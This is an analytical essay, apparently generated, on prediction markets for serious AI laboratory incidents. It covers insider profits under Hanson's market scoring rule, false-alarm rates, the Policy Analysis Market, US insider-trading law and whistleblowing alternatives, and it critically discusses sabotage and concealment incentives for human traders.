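Suppose an insider knows that the event has happened and thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody will confirm it in time. Yes is then worth about $0.60, and the insider will buy at any lower price. The insider also gives up interest while waiting, which comes to $2,400 on $60,000 held for a year at 4%. If the company can keep the event secret for good, Yes is worth almost nothing and the price doesn't move.

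Only a judge with access to the facts could solve that problem. California's Office of Emergency Services will receive confidential incident reports and, if the law allowed it, could tell the judge "yes" or "no" without giving details.

The three deadlines help readers interpret a price rise. If the chance of such an incident is 0.5% in any week, the January, March and December contracts should open at about $0.02, $0.06 and $0.23. If a break-in has already happened in January, all three will pay, so informed buying should push them to similar prices. If traders have only become more worried about the coming year, the December price should rise much more than the January one.

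### What an insider could earn

An automated dealer can quote a price even when nobody else is trading. The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows how a sponsor can pay for one at a limited cost. Anyone may change the market's current probability from $p_0$ to $p_1$. The dealer then settles with that trader as follows:

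$$\text{if the event happens: } b\,\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} \qquad\qquad \text{if it does not: } b\,\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

The sponsor chooses $b$, the liquidity parameter. A larger $b$ means that moving the price takes more money and earns more if the trader is right. Traders expect to earn the most by moving the price exactly to their own honest estimate. With $b$ at $100,000 and an opening price of 2%, the amounts are:

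| Trader moves the price from 2% to | Loss if no event | Gain if the event happens | Average profit if the trader's estimate is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8,500 | $161,000 | $8,400 |
| 50% | $67,000 | $322,000 | $127,000 |
| 90% | $228,000 | $381,000 | $320,000 |

The sponsor can lose at most $391,000, if traders push the price to 100% and the event occurs. If 2% was a fair opening price, the average loss is below $10,000 per contract, because most contracts end without an incident. Hanson's rule can also cover all three deadlines as one set of outcomes, which keeps the sponsor's maximum loss at $391,000. Three separate dealers could together lose about $820,000 on an incident in January.

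The first person to trade gets the best terms. Moving the price from 2% to 10% earns $161,000 at a risk of $8,500, while moving it from 10% to 50% earns the same amount at a risk of $59,000. Two insiders who know of each other would therefore trade quickly, unlike Kyle's single insider, who buys slowly to stay hidden.

The subsidy pays traders far less for suspecting that an accident will happen than for being nearly sure that one already has. An engineer who puts the chance of an accident at 10%, like the Thiokol engineer in the earlier example, would earn $8,400 on average and lose money nine times out of ten. Someone who is 90% sure that the accident has already happened would earn about 38 times as much. So the market would mostly reward news of accidents that had already happened. That news can still help other organizations at risk from the same fault, but people would have little reason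 to trade while someone could still prevent the accident.

Even $322,000 may be too little to tempt a well-paid employee to trade. Suppose dismissal would cost the employee $1 million in future pay, and that anyone caught also loses the winnings. An employee certain to win $322,000 would come out ahead on average only if the chance of being caught were below 24%. The threat of prosecution lowers that threshold further. The soldier accused of betting on the Maduro raid faces five felony charges, according to Fortune (2026). The people most likely to trade are probably contractors, friends of employees and staff who are about to leave.

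Civil penalties alone can be much weaker. The CFTC found that George Santos, a former congressman, had bet on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address while posting misleading messages about his plans. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) reports that he had to give up $17,569.98, pay a $17,500 penalty and stop trading for three years. If money were the only punishment, a bet like that would make money on average unless the chance of being caught was above one half.

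### How often the alarm would be wrong

Fan and colleagues' seven-day warnings about wars and diplomacy give a rough idea of how common false alarms might be. The threshold that caught half of the events also gave false warnings on 5.7% of the days not followed by an event.

Serious AI incidents should be rarer than geopolitical events. If the chance is 0.5% a week, 10,000 days would include 50 that an incident followed within a week. The same threshold would catch 25 of them and raise about 564 false alarms on the other 9,950 days, so only about 4% of its warnings would be right. The table also shows a stricter rule, which gives a warning only when the whole ladder implies a chance of at least 50% within seven days:

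| Warning rule | Share of events caught | Right when 3.9% of days precede an event | Right when 0.5% do | Warning days per year at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that catches half | 50% | 26.5% | about 4% | about 21 |
| Whole ladder at 50% or more | 18.8% | 44.5% | about 9% | about 4 |

These figures are probably too favorable for AI incidents. Newspapers often report rising tension before a war, and prices can follow the news, but a test network connected to the internet by mistake produces no such news. The share of incidents caught could therefore be well below half.

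A warning that is right about 4.2% of the time raises the estimated chance of an incident from one in 200 to about one in 24. Whether to act on it depends on the cost of the response. Suppose an incident would cost a company $10 million, and checking its access logs and test networks would prevent a quarter of that loss. The check would be worth about $105,000 per warning (4.2% of $2.5 million), so it would be worth doing for $20,000. Shutting down a service at a cost of $2 million would not be worth it even if it prevented the whole loss, because 4.2% of $10 million is only $420,000.

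Other responses that pass this test include changing passwords, making extra backups, putting an emergency team on call and asking the laboratory what happened. Stopping a training run or warning the public would usually fail it.

Someone could also set off a false alarm on purpose by pushing up the price. If nothing has happened, moving the price from 2% to 50% costs $67,000, and moving it to 10% costs only $8,500. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, show that manipulators can make prices more accurate on average, because the money they lose attracts informed traders. Here, though, the people who know that nothing has happened are the laboratory's own staff. If they are not allowed to trade, outsiders have to correct the price by guessing.

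### The Policy Analysis Market

The US government once came close to opening a market on disasters. In 2000 Michael Foster of the National Science Foundation persuaded DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund work on prediction markets, according to Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. DARPA described the program, FutureMAP, as a way to explore how futures markets might "predict and thereby prevent terrorist attacks" (*FutureMAP Program Canceled*, DARPA, 2003).

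Its best-known part, the Policy Analysis Market, would have let people trade on coups, the stability of governments and other events in the Middle East. One example shown to Congress concerned a biological attack on Israel. Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003) says the market was due to open on 1 August 2003 and to be fully running by 1 October.

*A Case for Terror Futures?* (2003) records that in late July, Senator Ron Wyden called the idea of a federal betting parlor on terrorism "ridiculous" and "grotesque". Senator Tom Daschle said it might give people a reason to commit acts of terrorism. The economist Joseph Stiglitz similarly said that traders might profit from the events they bet on. DARPA canceled the program on 29 July, three days before the planned opening.

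Hanson, who had worked on the project, replied that intelligence agencies already pay unsavory people for information, and that a market avoids such compromises. The market never opened, so nobody learned whether it would have predicted anything. Macey and Enriques think the critics were right about some of its contracts, such as a bet on a biological attack, which could reward an attacker. A bet on a change of government in Iran seems harmless to them.

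### Arguments over insiders

Hanson still wants insiders in these markets, telling Fortune in 2026, "You want them trading." Macey and Enriques explain why event contracts might deserve different treatment from shares. Share prices help decide which companies get capital, and insider trading can discourage ordinary investors. An event contract finances nothing, so its benefit to society is almost entirely the information in its price, and banning informed traders would remove much of that benefit.

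Another essay, *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, applies the argument to AI laboratories. It suggests subsidizing markets so that the public and policymakers can learn what happens inside the companies. The argument is serious because outsiders know little about the laboratories beyond what they publish. The essay also acknowledges that markets might leak dangerous information and lead people to behave worse.

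An insider could also cause the incident. A tester who has bought Yes could connect a closed network to the internet, and the mistakes of 2026 show how easily that could pass for an accident. *Prediction Markets are for Outcomes Beyond Our Control* points out that the least likely outcome offers the best odds. Here, a $0.02 share pays $1 if the incident happens. Hanson's dealer weakens the temptation by raising the price as the trader buys. Someone who moves the price from $0.02 to $0.50 pays an average of about $0.17 a share and gets back about six times the stake, rather than the fifty times they would get if every share were $0.02.

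Macey and Enriques favor informed trading, but they would probably reject the contract for this reason. They want exchanges to refuse "sabotage-payoff" contracts, such as bets on a website outage or a blackout, because engineers and sometimes outsiders can cause the event. They compare the rule to the law that stops people from insuring a stranger's life. *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* reports that French authorities are investigating whether someone used a hair dryer on an airport's temperature sensor to win weather bets. Covering four companies does not remove the risk, because one person at any of them could cause an incident.

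Traders could also profit from hiding an incident. A manager who pushes the price from 50% back to 2% earns $67,000 if no evidence appears in time. Yes holders profit from disclosure, so someone could buy Yes shares and then send documents to a newspaper. Muddy Waters did something similar with the pacemaker flaws. Such a leak would give the public real information, but from someone who profits from making the incident sound worse.

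Attackers can read prices too. If the price had jumped on 6 July 2026, when OpenAI privately told JFrog about a flaw in its software, hackers might have gone looking for the cause. Because the invented contract names no product, its price would be of little use to either attackers or defenders. A contract on a particular product would be more useful to both.

The greatest harm may be to cooperation inside companies. The dispute over the extinction statement suggested that managers who expect bets on an incident have a reason to tell fewer people about it. A smaller group might take longer to find the fault or warn the victims. The market's warning would be right only about one time in 24, so even a short delay could outweigh its value.

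### Who may trade under US law

In share markets, people break the law if they trade on important secret information in breach of a duty to the company or to whoever gave them the information. Event contracts mostly fall under the CFTC's anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1, which is narrower. Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, explain that having secret information is not enough to make a trade illegal. The trader must have obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty of trust and confidence to its source. Applied to an AI incident, the test probably gives these results:

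| Who trades | Probably illegal? |
|---|---|
| A laboratory engineer bound to confidentiality | Yes |
| An employee of the company that runs the tests | Yes, if bound to confidentiality |
| The engineer's friend, who knows the tip broke a promise | Yes |
| A staff member at the victim | Depends on the duty to that employer |
| A researcher who finds traces on a public website | No |

Other laws leave gaps. Mitts and Ofir note that insider trading law for securities probably doesn't cover most event contracts, and that prosecutors who use the wire fraud law must show that the information had commercial value to its owner. An unreleased model's launch date clearly has such value, but it is harder to say whether information about an embarrassing accident does. Mitts and Ofir propose that the CFTC write rules confirming that employees and soldiers who use confidential information to bet break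 Rule 180.1.

Pending bills would do little about trading by AI company staff. Mitts and Ofir describe a House bill, H.R. 7004, that covers federal officials and congressional staff. Dawson (2026) reports in *New bill aims to ban stock trading and prediction market betting* that Representative Maggie Goodlander's bill would ban betting by senior officials.

In June 2026 the CFTC proposed rules on which contracts an exchange may list. The agency would consider whether a contract involves unlawful activity, terrorism or war, among other things, and whether it is against the public interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC proposes new rules for events contracts on prediction markets*. It is usually a crime for a person to break into a computer on purpose, so a contract on AI break-ins might need the agency's approval. Under guidance from March 2026, exchanges should also list only contracts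 that are not easy to manipulate, according to The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets*.

The exchanges go further than the law. Kalshi and Polymarket prohibit employees from trading contracts tied to their employers, so staff at all four laboratories would be barred from the invented contract. Kalshi compares customers' names with employment records and other public data, and it opened more than 200 investigations in the first quarter of 2026 (*'Survival is at stake'*, ABC News, 2026). From 29 January 2027, a new CFTC rule will also make exchanges collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). These measures would make it harder for the people best placed to warn the public to trade on a regulated exchange, but anyone willing to evade an offshore site's controls could still trade there.

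Employers also ban trading on inside information, and OpenAI dismissed an employee for breaking its policy. Because the anti-fraud rule requires that the trader deceive the source of the information, a laboratory could probably make its employees' trades legal by allowing them in advance. But a laboratory seems to have little reason to allow public bets on its own failures.

A market inside the company is more realistic. Hanson's *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (2007) describes internal markets at Google where employees bet play money for fun and managers ignored the results. A laboratory could run one on whether a test system will reach the internet, and could show the prices to its safety staff or a regulator. Such a market might have given the on-call staff at OpenAI who saw the alerts in May and July a way to combine what they knew. The prices would be hidden from attackers,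 but also from the public.

### Whistleblowers and mandatory reports

A person who knows about an incident can also report it to a regulator or a journalist. California's frontier AI law protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they alert the authorities, or managers who can act, to a serious danger. It also requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Companies must report some incidents within the deadlines described earlier.

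| | Insider trading on the contract | Protected whistleblowing | Mandatory reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Public within minutes of a trade, if the price moves enough | Days or longer, because someone has to check the claim | 72 hours in New York from 2027, 15 days in California |
| Detail | One probability | Documents, names and technical facts | Facts that the law requires, often confidential |
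| Risk to the person | Dismissal, prosecution and loss of the stake | Retaliation, which the law forbids in some cases | Little, because the company reports |
| Main weakness | About 24 warnings for each correct one | Depends on one person's courage | Covers only incidents that the company recognizes and the law defines |

In Google's case, other users of Irregular's test networks would have learned from a price rise in early August only that something had gone wrong somewhere. An employee's report could have identified the fault to look for. The press revealed the break-ins without any betting, but only after seven weeks.

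Rewards do not require a market either. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. A sponsor willing to lose $391,000 on an event contract could offer the same money for the first verified report of a serious incident. An insider could still cause an incident to claim the reward, but would have to reveal their identity to someone and explain how they knew. The sponsor would receive evidence instead of a price, and a false alarm would cost only what it took to check it.

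A market could still help a regulator decide when to ask questions. If the regulator could demand test logs from four companies whenever the price passed a set level, each warning would take a few letters and some staff time. On the assumptions above, the price would be above that level on about 21 days a year, many of them consecutive, so the regulator might need to write only a few times.
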